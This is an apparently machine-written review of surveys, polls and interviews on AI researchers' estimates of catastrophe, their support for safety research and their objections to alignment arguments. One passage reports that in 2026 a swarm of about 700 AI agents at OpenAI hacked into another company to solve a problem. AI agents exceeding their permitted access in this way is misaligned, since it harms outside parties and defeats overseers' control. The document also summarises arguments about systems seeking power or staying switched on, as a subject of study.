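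Grace doubts that they would. Somebody who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they also meant a tiny fraction. If a few comparisons were enough to lower the estimate, people who have thought a lot about the subject should already give lower numbers than those who have not, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. As far as she knew, researchers had observed the lightning effect only once.

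These are good reasons to think that respondents did not mean one in a million, but they do not show that 5% is a stable belief. A future round could easily test how AI researchers react to the lightning example by giving it to half the respondents. So far, AI researchers' own estimates have varied by about a factor of two with the wording. That is a large difference for estimating the size of the risk, but not enough to remove the concern.

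Grace answers the broader objection by arguing that governments already act on guesses about the future, usually unstated ones, and that the guesses of thousands of relatively well-informed people are often better. She does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. The complaint that probabilities hide diversity seems mistaken, since the 2023 paper plots hundreds of individual answers, ranging from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. The complaint applies better to the news coverage, because a headline can fit little more than the median.

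### Whether worried people are more likely to reply

The 85% of researchers who did not answer in 2023 could have quite different views from those who did. Grace thinks a large bias is implausible, partly because about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Safety researchers are probably more willing than others to take part, but there cannot be many of them in the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

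Her best evidence comes from people who had thought about those effects only "a little" or "very little". Their median was also 5%, and because they had discussed the subject a few times at most, they had little reason to use the survey to promote a cause. This answers the charge that activists produced the result. But some of these people could not remember ever having thought about the question, which supports the critic who suspected that many researchers have no settled probability and come up with one when asked.

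Bias could come from the organisers' reputation as well as the topic. In 2022 Grace varied the names and logos on some invitations, using different combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, or none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She was trying to raise the response rate, not run a careful experiment, but there was no sign that MIRI's logo attracted researchers or put them off.

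In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded at about two thirds of the average rate. They expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate would have made the survey understate the field's concern.

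Even with these checks, a modest difference between respondents and nonrespondents would shift the median. In the question on long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone on the mailing list would fall below 5%. A gap of nine points is plausible.

About 1,560 published AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered 0%, that is more than 8% of the researchers the survey reached. Grace says one reason to run the survey is that people used to claim nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which the responses disprove.

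### What worries researchers most

The UCL team sampled more broadly, drawing 99,516 names at random from people who had written papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, an online repository. The list therefore included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The survey was in English, offered no payment and ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

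O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited (5,318 people) completed it, and 4.3% (4,260) were included in the analysis. Grace compares "4%" for this UCL survey with 15% for the ESPAI, which unfairly favours the ESPAI because her 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. About 14% of those invited finished the ESPAI's 2023 round, which is still clearly higher than UCL's 5.3%. The 2024 round's advantage was smaller, since the people in its analysis were only about 8% of those invited.

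The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote something. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer. No worry dominated:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
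| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. It probably undercounts those worried about the kind of catastrophe described in the ESPAI, because the team coded several related worries separately. These include "disempowerment" (1.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified worries about safety (1.6%), such as one respondent's fear that AGI is coming before anyone is ready for it. Together with existential risk and alignment, these categories add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers belong to more than one category and others have nothing to do with catastrophe. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might be counted under malicious use instead. Even so, at least five out of six people who answered were most worried about something other than AI escaping human control.

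About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so they may have disagreed about what the term means as much as about what will happen. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. (O'Donovan and colleagues label these figures as covering both categories, but they look too low for the two combined and would fit either one alone.) Hype worried 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

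Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. But two thirds wanted AI's creators to be held responsible for its effects.

The same person could contribute to both headlines. Suppose that Chloe, who works on video generation, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity and is certain that fake videos will mislead voters in the next election. She would honestly answer "5%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, and "fake videos" when UCL asks what worries her most. If every researcher were like Chloe, the ESPAI's median would be 5%, and UCL would have found nobody whose main worry was existential risk.

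ESPAI respondents rank their worries much as UCL's do, although UCL criticises the ESPAI for its focus on existential risk. In 2023, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest figure for any of eleven scenarios. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, the figure for false information was 83%, well above those for a loss of control, which were 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

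UCL's result is therefore no reason to reject the ESPAI's. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". But the question asked for one main worry, so the 3% doesn't show how many people have a serious second one. Chloe might be glad to see governments spend billions on preventing extinction and still not be counted in the 3%.

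Her ranking does look odd in terms of expected value. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to argue that fake videos are worse. Chloe may care more about harms she is sure of, or about the next few years, since the extinction question has no deadline. Or she may not really believe the 5%. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but under any of them she has no obvious reason to join an organisation that works on loss of control.

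### AI scientists, AAAI members and safety leaders

Other surveys find a similar mixture of hope and concern. In a 2025 paper, Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, who consider this survey more robust than most, the largest group (40.9%) was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were "ambiguous", 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and almost nobody was indifferent. The response rate was 8%, so non-response could have skewed these results too. The ambivalent group may explain why researchers can look worried in a survey that asks about danger and enthusiastic in one that asks whether the benefits are worth it.

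In a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When they had to choose, 77% prioritised AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. The first result may help to explain the low ranking of existential risk, since people often don't worry about it because they believe AGI is far off. The second result is weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than it looks, because few people would tell a survey that they prefer unacceptable risks, and members could choose the safer-sounding answer without thinking about extinction.

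People who lead AI safety work are more pessimistic. A February 2026 poll of 59 of them found a median estimate of 25%, two and a half times the latest ESPAI median. But in the 2024 ESPAI, 26% of respondents, or nearly 400 conference authors, gave a probability of 25% or higher, which makes them at least as pessimistic as the typical safety leader. Presumably most of them did not work mainly on safety.

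The comparison is rough, because the polls were fourteen months apart and differences in wording can easily change the answers. But if it is approximately right, there are far more very worried AI researchers than people at safety organisations. Something other than P(doom) must then separate the two groups, as the expected-value reasoning about Ana and Ben predicted.

### Panels that forecast catastrophes short of extinction

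Some expert panels have given much higher probabilities for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 international experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if things carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

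This is less startling given that the threshold for catastrophe was either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could conceivably cause such losses without killing anyone. The risks also overlap, since a single disaster could easily involve both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, which the experts put among the most severe. The results are little guide to the risk of extinction, but they suggest that experts who give it a low probability may still expect serious trouble soon. The experts' top five also included false information, which agrees with the ESPAI and UCL results.

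The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, and later checks their predictions against events. According to insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, Bloomberg considers the institute's polls the best attempt at such forecasts that it knows of. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Such a catastrophe need not be existential, so the answers are not comparable with the ESPAI's. Bloomberg concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

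Such figures are easy to misreport. The institute asked the same panel what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as if it were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, as readers noted under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. An expected share of the panel is different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

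Experts and skilled forecasters also disagreed widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding the few who said exactly zero, the 5th percentile estimate was less than one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The spread of opinion in the ESPAI therefore does not seem to come only from asking people with no forecasting practice.

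### Opinions since the summer of 2026

Most of these answers are now old. Researchers took the ESPAI in October 2023 and December 2024 and the UCL survey in mid-2024. The AAAI survey and the study by Bao and her colleagues came out in 2025. The largest samples predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, when AI agents became reliable enough for companies to hand them whole tasks. The more recent polls of safety leaders and forecasters also predate the summer of 2026, when a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts. Other AI companies then disclosed similar incidents.

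Researchers may have become more worried since then, but new AI systems don't necessarily raise their estimates of catastrophe by much. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI. They brought the expected date of machines that outperform people at every task 13 years closer, but the mean probability of catastrophe rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences where the ESPAI finds researchers to survey, so even a new round could miss many of the people who know most about the latest systems.

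The only researcher poll from after the incidents is small. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if they were a random sample, which is doubtful, each percentage could be off by about ten points. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

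The poll did find strong concern about AI that improves itself. Of the respondents, 30.4% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% ruled it out. Answering these questions takes less commitment than giving a probability, and some answers are hard to reconcile: 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to build it. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even after that summer, most respondents thought the major risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society, much as UCL's respondents had two years earlier.

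## Surveys of whether researchers want more safety work and whom they trust to do it

About seven in ten AI researchers want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This is the closest measure of support in the large surveys, and the share is far higher than the 3.4% who named existential risk as their main worry. But respondents were endorsing research that others would do and fund. When AI Impacts asked about one central problem in safety research, most called it important and hard, though they generally did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

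### How much priority safety research should get

In the ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues ask some respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They define this as AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the potential risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. Reducing risk only by making a system more capable does not count, so giving a self-driving car better vision is not safety research, even if it prevents crashes. Proving that the car's software will always brake for a pedestrian would count.

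The team gave four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. In 2023 the team added finding and reducing bias in AI models as a fifth example for some respondents. Their answers differed from the others' by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

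| Round | Respondents in the whole survey | Wanted "more" or "much more" priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | just under 70% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but only some of those people got this question (1,329 in 2023). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, gives the 2016 percentage and adds that 12% wanted less priority for such research. Portfolio reports the 2024 figure. DailyAI also quotes an AI Impacts post describing the share who answered "much more" as "way up since 2016".

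Nearly all of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That year's survey round ran from 12 June to 3 August. Over the next two rounds, which followed widely publicised advances in AI, the share rose by only two or three points.

Rising fear of extinction does not explain the increase very well either. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in both 2016 and 2023, while the share wanting more safety research grew by almost half. Support may have grown because researchers had seen more everyday harm from AI products by 2022, or because safety had become a more respectable subject.

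Respondents judged safety research against the amount "currently" done, which grew a great deal between 2016 and 2024. A researcher who wanted a fixed amount should therefore have switched at some point from "more" to "about the same". The share answering "more" did not fall, so the amount researchers want has apparently grown too. This inference assumes they know roughly how much safety research exists, which is doubtful. Field found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and he notes that earlier surveys did not measure this familiarity.

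The finding that most researchers want more safety research is fairly secure. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, for an online forum, a reader objected that many researchers who are not concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. That could well have raised the figure. But with a 15% response rate, support among all the researchers invited would fall below half only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents wanted more safety research, which is 24 percentage points lower than among respondents. A nine-point gap would be enough to bring the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes below 5%.

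Many researchers who want more safety research do not want AI progress to slow down. Asked in 2023 about the best pace for AI progress, about 35% of respondents chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Even if everyone who wanted a slowdown also wanted more safety research, at least 35% of respondents wanted more safety research without a slowdown. They could support funding a laboratory that studies how neural networks work but oppose FLI's call for a pause.

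The 2024 answers on the pace of progress were split almost evenly, though support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the small Cybernews poll from October 2026, with supporters of a complete stop added to those who wanted a slowdown, in which case it is not independent evidence.

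### An important problem that can wait

A second group of ESPAI questions concerns an argument by Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that with a highly capable AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The paperclip-making AI would be an extreme case. Respondents read a summary of the argument and said whether it points at an important problem. They also said how valuable it is to work on this problem today, and how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI.

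In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. 36% rated it "harder" than other problems in AI, and 21% rated it "much harder". Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The 2016 answers followed a similar pattern. According to AI Impacts, two thirds of respondents thought the alignment problem was at least moderately important, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. AI Impacts described the results as broad support for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is fair for the premises, but if the conclusion is that more people should work on alignment now, most respondents rejected it.

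The gap between "important" and "worth working on now" may have narrowed since then, but it has not closed. In 2023, respondents did not generally rate alignment as more valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts' summary for 2016 uses a looser standard, counting researchers as supporters even if they rated alignment only as valuable as other problems. Many people could therefore have moved from "less valuable" to "as valuable" between the two surveys without changing the 2023 finding.

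Readers of the 2023 results disagreed over whether it was reasonable not to rank alignment among the field's most important problems. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that this "seems crazy". The opposing argument used a maxim usually credited to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem's importance depends on whether you have a reasonable way to attack it, not on its consequences. Time travel, for example, would have enormous consequences, but no sensible physicist works on it. If respondents had used "important" in Hamming's sense, their answers on importance and on value would have been nearly the same. Most seem to have meant that a solution would matter a lot, and to have judged separately whether anyone could make progress.

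The ratings on value may be lower partly because researchers rated the problem as harder than others, and a year of work on a much harder problem will probably achieve less. Researchers who, like Ben, doubt that present work can remove much of the danger can call alignment very important and still work on something else. Timing is another possible reason, since the combined forecast in 2023 still put machines that outperform people at every task decades away.

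Researchers may also accept Russell's premise but doubt that it leads to catastrophe. In 2023 the team asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Among respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point. But "take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. A machine that misreads its instructions but does not seek power is a serious engineering problem. Engineers can often fix such problems after they appear, so a researcher who expects that kind of machine has less reason to start safety work early.

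Researchers also seem able to consider Russell's problem important without believing in runaway progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of respondents in 2016 thought the argument for an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. Two thirds thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, so some people presumably held both views.

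The answers on alignment and on safety research seem somewhat inconsistent. If society should shift effort towards safety research, an extra researcher there should be worth more than one elsewhere, yet rating an extra alignment researcher no more valuable than one on speech recognition implies that the present division between those two fields is about right. The most likely explanation is that alignment is only one part of safety research as the ESPAI defines it, and that many respondents wanted more of the other parts. Some may also have imagined new money for safety rather than colleagues leaving their own field, which would be less encouraging for a safety organisation that needs to recruit those colleagues.

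### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

The ESPAI questions don't cover who should do safety work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to doing so. It reports a 2019 survey, conducted before the current AI boom, of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

The team asked how much respondents trusted various bodies to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A strong majority also wanted AI safety research to have priority. If that majority was comparable to the one in the ESPAI, much of the growth in support since 2016 happened in the first three years.

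The comparison is only approximate, because Zhang's team changed the wording of many questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), this means much of the 2019 data cannot be compared directly with the other rounds. But the team also recontacted people who had answered the 2016 survey, so the same individuals can be followed over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports predictions from 296 of the researchers surveyed in 2019, describes them as optimistic about how advances in AI would affect humanity, so in this survey too, support for safety research went together with optimism.

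Zhang's team also checked for bias by looking up demographic details of people who had not replied. Anderljung recommended the method to AI Impacts in the discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and AI Impacts made a similar comparison in its next round. The method can detect whether women or industry researchers reply less often but, as an AI Impacts researcher pointed out in reply, it can't directly detect whether people who dislike the subject do.

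The trust ratings date from 2019, before Anthropic existed, before OpenAI had released a product with a mass audience, and before any government had an AI safety institute. They therefore do not show what researchers think of these organisations today. Facebook's low rating, compared with moderate ones for its competitors, suggests that researchers judged companies individually rather than simply being for or against industry.

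High trust in scientific organisations should help safety organisations that researchers regard as scientific. A body that tests models and publishes its methods could probably earn some of that trust, but it would be harder for a campaign group or an institute whose papers look unfamiliar to machine-learning researchers. Trust to act "in the public interest" is also more clearly about good intentions than skill, so a researcher could be sure that an organisation means well and still consider its research useless.

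In 2023 the ESPAI team asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Grace and colleagues think this may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI, and the public is the natural reading of "people". Still, safety organisations are among the main groups that spread such concerns, and a researcher who thinks the concerns rest on mistakes will probably be slow to trust those organisations.

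### Responsibility and auditing

More recent work has surveyed experts on who is responsible for dealing with AI's risks, which is different from whom they trust. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts rated both the risks and this responsibility in late 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into how far an actor should take the lead on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk, and how much it contributes to the harm. The experts placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors such as governments.

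A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that the experts trust an organisation. An oil company is responsible for cleaning up its own spill because it caused the spill and owns the ships, but few people would call it trustworthy for that reason. The experts could, without contradiction, want AI developers to lead on safety and want somebody else to check their work. By the same definition, a small safety non-profit would score low on resources and on causing harm, even if the experts admired it.

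The panel is also a poor guide to ordinary machine-learning researchers. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, which could be at a safety organisation, or at least three substantive research contributions in AI governance. Some volunteered through a public form, and others joined after a colleague nominated them. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 20% completed the survey.

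The panel raised a doubt about independent auditing but did not measure opinion on it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes one participant who imagined 100 or 200 linked AI agents running in the United States, Europe and Asia, and asked who would be able to audit them. The remark suggests that auditing would be difficult, but it could equally support giving auditors more money or preventing anyone from deploying such systems.

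### What a tick in a box can show

Respondents can agree that society should do more without giving anything up. The ESPAI question does not set a budget or name anything that would be cut to fund the extra research. People readily say yes to many such questions. If Grace's team asked the same researchers whether society should put more effort into medical research or clean water, large majorities would probably agree, and few of them would then retrain as doctors or engineers. The 72% figure is good evidence that researchers do not think safety research is a waste of time, but weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

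They may also want different kinds of safety work. Chloe, the researcher who worries about fake videos, could answer "much more" because she wants better ways to detect them. A colleague who builds medical software could give the same answer because he wants proof that his program will never recommend a fatal dose. A third might have human extinction in mind. All three fit the survey's definition, but only the third has an obvious reason to support MIRI. Consistent with this, the answers hardly changed when the survey named bias as a fifth example of safety research, probably because many respondents already had a broad idea of safety. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of university and industry researchers put existential risk first, so knowing Chloe's employer would tell us little about which kind of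 safety she meant.

Even some people who care about extinction might have a reason to answer "less". When one participant in the LessWrong discussion could not see why anyone would think more safety work was bad for the world, another replied that it would be bad if it did not make AI safer and instead strengthened lobbying for harmful policies, or for rules that protect established companies from competitors. This is an objection to particular organisations, which respondents cannot express in their answers to the ESPAI question.

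The ESPAI has no question about whether respondents have donated to a safety organisation, applied to work at one or publicly endorsed one, or whether they would. Zhang's trust ratings don't show this either, since people trust many institutions that they never help. The surveys therefore cover some of the views that could lead researchers to support safety organisations, but not whether they would choose a particular one to support.

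In a future survey, AI Impacts could cheaply test whether researchers who think extinction is more likely are also more willing to support safety organisations. It could let respondents keep their $50 reward, send it to a safety organisation of their choice or send it to another charity, then compare the choices of people who gave a 25% chance of extinction with those of people who gave 1%. This would be the first large measurement of support in which expressing support cost respondents money. However, a $50 gift would reveal little about who would change jobs, and some respondents might give simply to please the organisers.

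## Interviews and reading experiments that put the arguments to researchers

Tick-box surveys can show how many researchers are worried, but not why. An interviewer can present the case for concern to a researcher, hear the objections and ask months later whether anything changed. Such interviews help test an explanation favoured by some people in AI safety, that most researchers are unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments. If that is right, a good conversation or essay should make many of them worry and lead some to help with safety work.

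### Kruel's emailed interviews

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed questions about AI risk to researchers and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his standard email, in which he explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position and wanted to find out how academics saw the risks.

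Kruel asked researchers when they expected human-level AI, and how likely human extinction was if somebody built such an AI "badly", meaning that it could modify itself and nobody had proved it safe. He asked whether it could quickly make itself far more intelligent than people, and how AI compared with other existential risks. In most versions he also asked whether reducing the danger needed less money, no more, a little more, much more or vastly more. One LessWrong reader complained that this list was loaded, since it offered three increases and only one cut. The question is still useful because the later surveys mostly left out judgements about resources.

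| Respondent | Even odds of human-level AI by | Chance of extinction from badly built AI | Money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2028 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Much more |
| Abram Demski | 2027 | About 0.1% | Moderately more |
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 0.01% this century | A little more, rising as AGI approaches |
| Richard Carrier | 2040 | Around 1 in 100 billion billion, or less | A little more |
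| Michael Littman | 2062 | Practically zero | No answer |

The answers are only roughly comparable. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, took "human-level" to mean that machines could do about 80% of human jobs.

Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But he doubted that just spending more would help much, and thought it might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, because AI risk research would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. One LessWrong reader was more afraid of Legg than of the sceptics, because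 Legg understood the danger, ranked it first and kept advancing the technology anyway.

Some readers were puzzled that Nilsson gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would make itself superintelligent within five years, yet only a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this century. The two answers are consistent if he thought a superintelligence would probably be harmless or that people would keep it under control. His low estimate is also consistent with his support for "a little more" spending on a field that then had almost none, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify it. He called LessWrong's goals "extremely important", though he was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons and about global warming.

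Carrier, a historian, is the oddest case. He was one of the least worried people in the table and thought involuntary extinction by AI too unlikely to be worth ranking among other risks, but he followed and supported the work of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He estimated that one expert with real power to impose safeguards on Apple's assistant Siri would cost no more than $250,000 a year. He also wanted much more research on moral decision-making, mainly because it would help people behave better whether or not anyone built AGI. The most worried person in the table, by contrast, was building AI. Two people can't represent researchers in general, but they show that a person's support for safety organisations can be very different from what their P(doom) would suggest.

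Demski, then a doctoral student, had wanted to cooperate with the Singularity Institute. He emailed Yudkowsky about their shared interest in the foundations of logic, and Yudkowsky asked to speak by phone. On the call, Yudkowsky made the case for existential risk and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended the idea of working together because Yudkowsky thought publication too dangerous. Demski later wondered whether his answer had been rational or whether he was "clinging to normality". For his 0.1% estimate, he multiplied the chances that a human-level system would have long-term goals, escape socialisation by people, get computing power on the internet, have a goal that was very bad for humanity and face no rival of similar ability. The product was 0.045%, which he rounded up to allow for scenarios he had left out. He also saw a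 weakness in this method, since someone looking only for factors that lower the risk can always find another to multiply by.

Other respondents wanted no extra money. Brandon Rohrer wrote "No more". Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, saw no reason why a manufactured system would have any emotional attitude to people, friendly or hostile. He imagined a superintelligent question-answering machine as an unworldly scholar who just wants to be left alone to think. A reader replied that such a machine could still do harm, because gathering more resources would let it think more. They were disagreeing about the central argument for concern, which Hayes's reply did not really address.

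Percentages calculated from Kruel's interviews would mean very little, because he chose his sample informally, as he went along, and revised the questions between rounds. His list contains 36 people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. He interviewed Demski because a LessWrong regular had said he was afraid of Demski. Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied, and another researcher declined because his employer did not allow it.

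Kruel reported that one professor decided to research AI risk after their exchange. But the comments under some interviews were so dismissive that they may have harmed the cause. Kruel passed on a remark, apparently from one of the respondents: "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." A researcher whose first contact with the safety community went this way would have had a reason to avoid it that was unrelated to the size of the risk.

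One reader suggested that experts might be unconcerned because they did not know the formal theory of ideal AI, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns perfectly given unlimited computing power. Kruel added a question about it. Hayes answered that he knew the theory and did not consider it directly relevant to actual AI. Demski also knew it, and gave 0.1%. David Plaisted replied that his research did not relate to such questions, but he had long been surprised that people were not more concerned. These answers do not fit the reader's explanation, though three are too few to settle the matter.

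### Gates's 97 conversations

Kruel mostly sent questions without the arguments behind them. Vael Gates presented the arguments in conversation to 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates selected 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees were about 31 years old on average, 38 were doctoral students, and roughly two thirds worked only in universities.

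Gates first described how progress since 2012 might continue until an AI could replace people in every current job, including scientist and chief executive, and asked whether that would ever happen. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point in the conversation that it would. Of these, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years and 40% thought it would take 50 to 200 years.

Gates then presented the alignment argument, using the example of a company whose owners tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. A highly intelligent system may therefore fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates also presented the instrumental incentives argument, that almost any goal gives a system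 reasons to stay switched on.

At some point in their interviews, 55 people said the alignment argument was valid and 58 said it was not. Only 95 gave any answer, so at least 18 said both in one conversation. Gates's analysis counts these people as accepting the argument, which is generous. They could tick either box on a questionnaire, depending on what they had thought about last. Opinion on instrumental incentives was also fairly evenly split.

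The most common objections to the alignment argument were:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
- People are imperfectly aligned with each other too, which limits how bad the problem can be.
- Testing will catch dangerous behaviour before anyone deploys the system.
- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

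According to the second and fifth objections, the damage would be limited. The comparison with people is weak for a system far more capable than any person, because how dangerous human wrongdoers are depends partly on how much power they have. The fourth objection nearly assumes its conclusion, because the argument it responds to is that designers will choose a bad objective without realising it.

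The first and third are better, and matter more for support. A researcher can grant that misalignment would be terrible and still expect companies to fix it, because an AI that does not do what its owners want is a bad product. If so, a separate safety organisation has little to do. The reply is that commercial pressure leads companies to fix the faults customers notice, but a fault that appears only in a very capable system may not show up in time to be fixed. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much warning weaker systems give, which was hard to judge in 2022.

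Seventeen researchers were more concerned about misuse, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Acceptance of the alignment argument also seemed to vary by specialty. Most researchers in reinforcement learning accepted it, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision and natural-language processing. Reinforcement-learning researchers train systems by reward, and may have seen more of them collect the reward in ways nobody intended. But these groups were small, and deep-learning researchers went from mostly rejecting the argument to mostly accepting it when Gates's team classified researchers by their Google Scholar profiles instead of their own descriptions.

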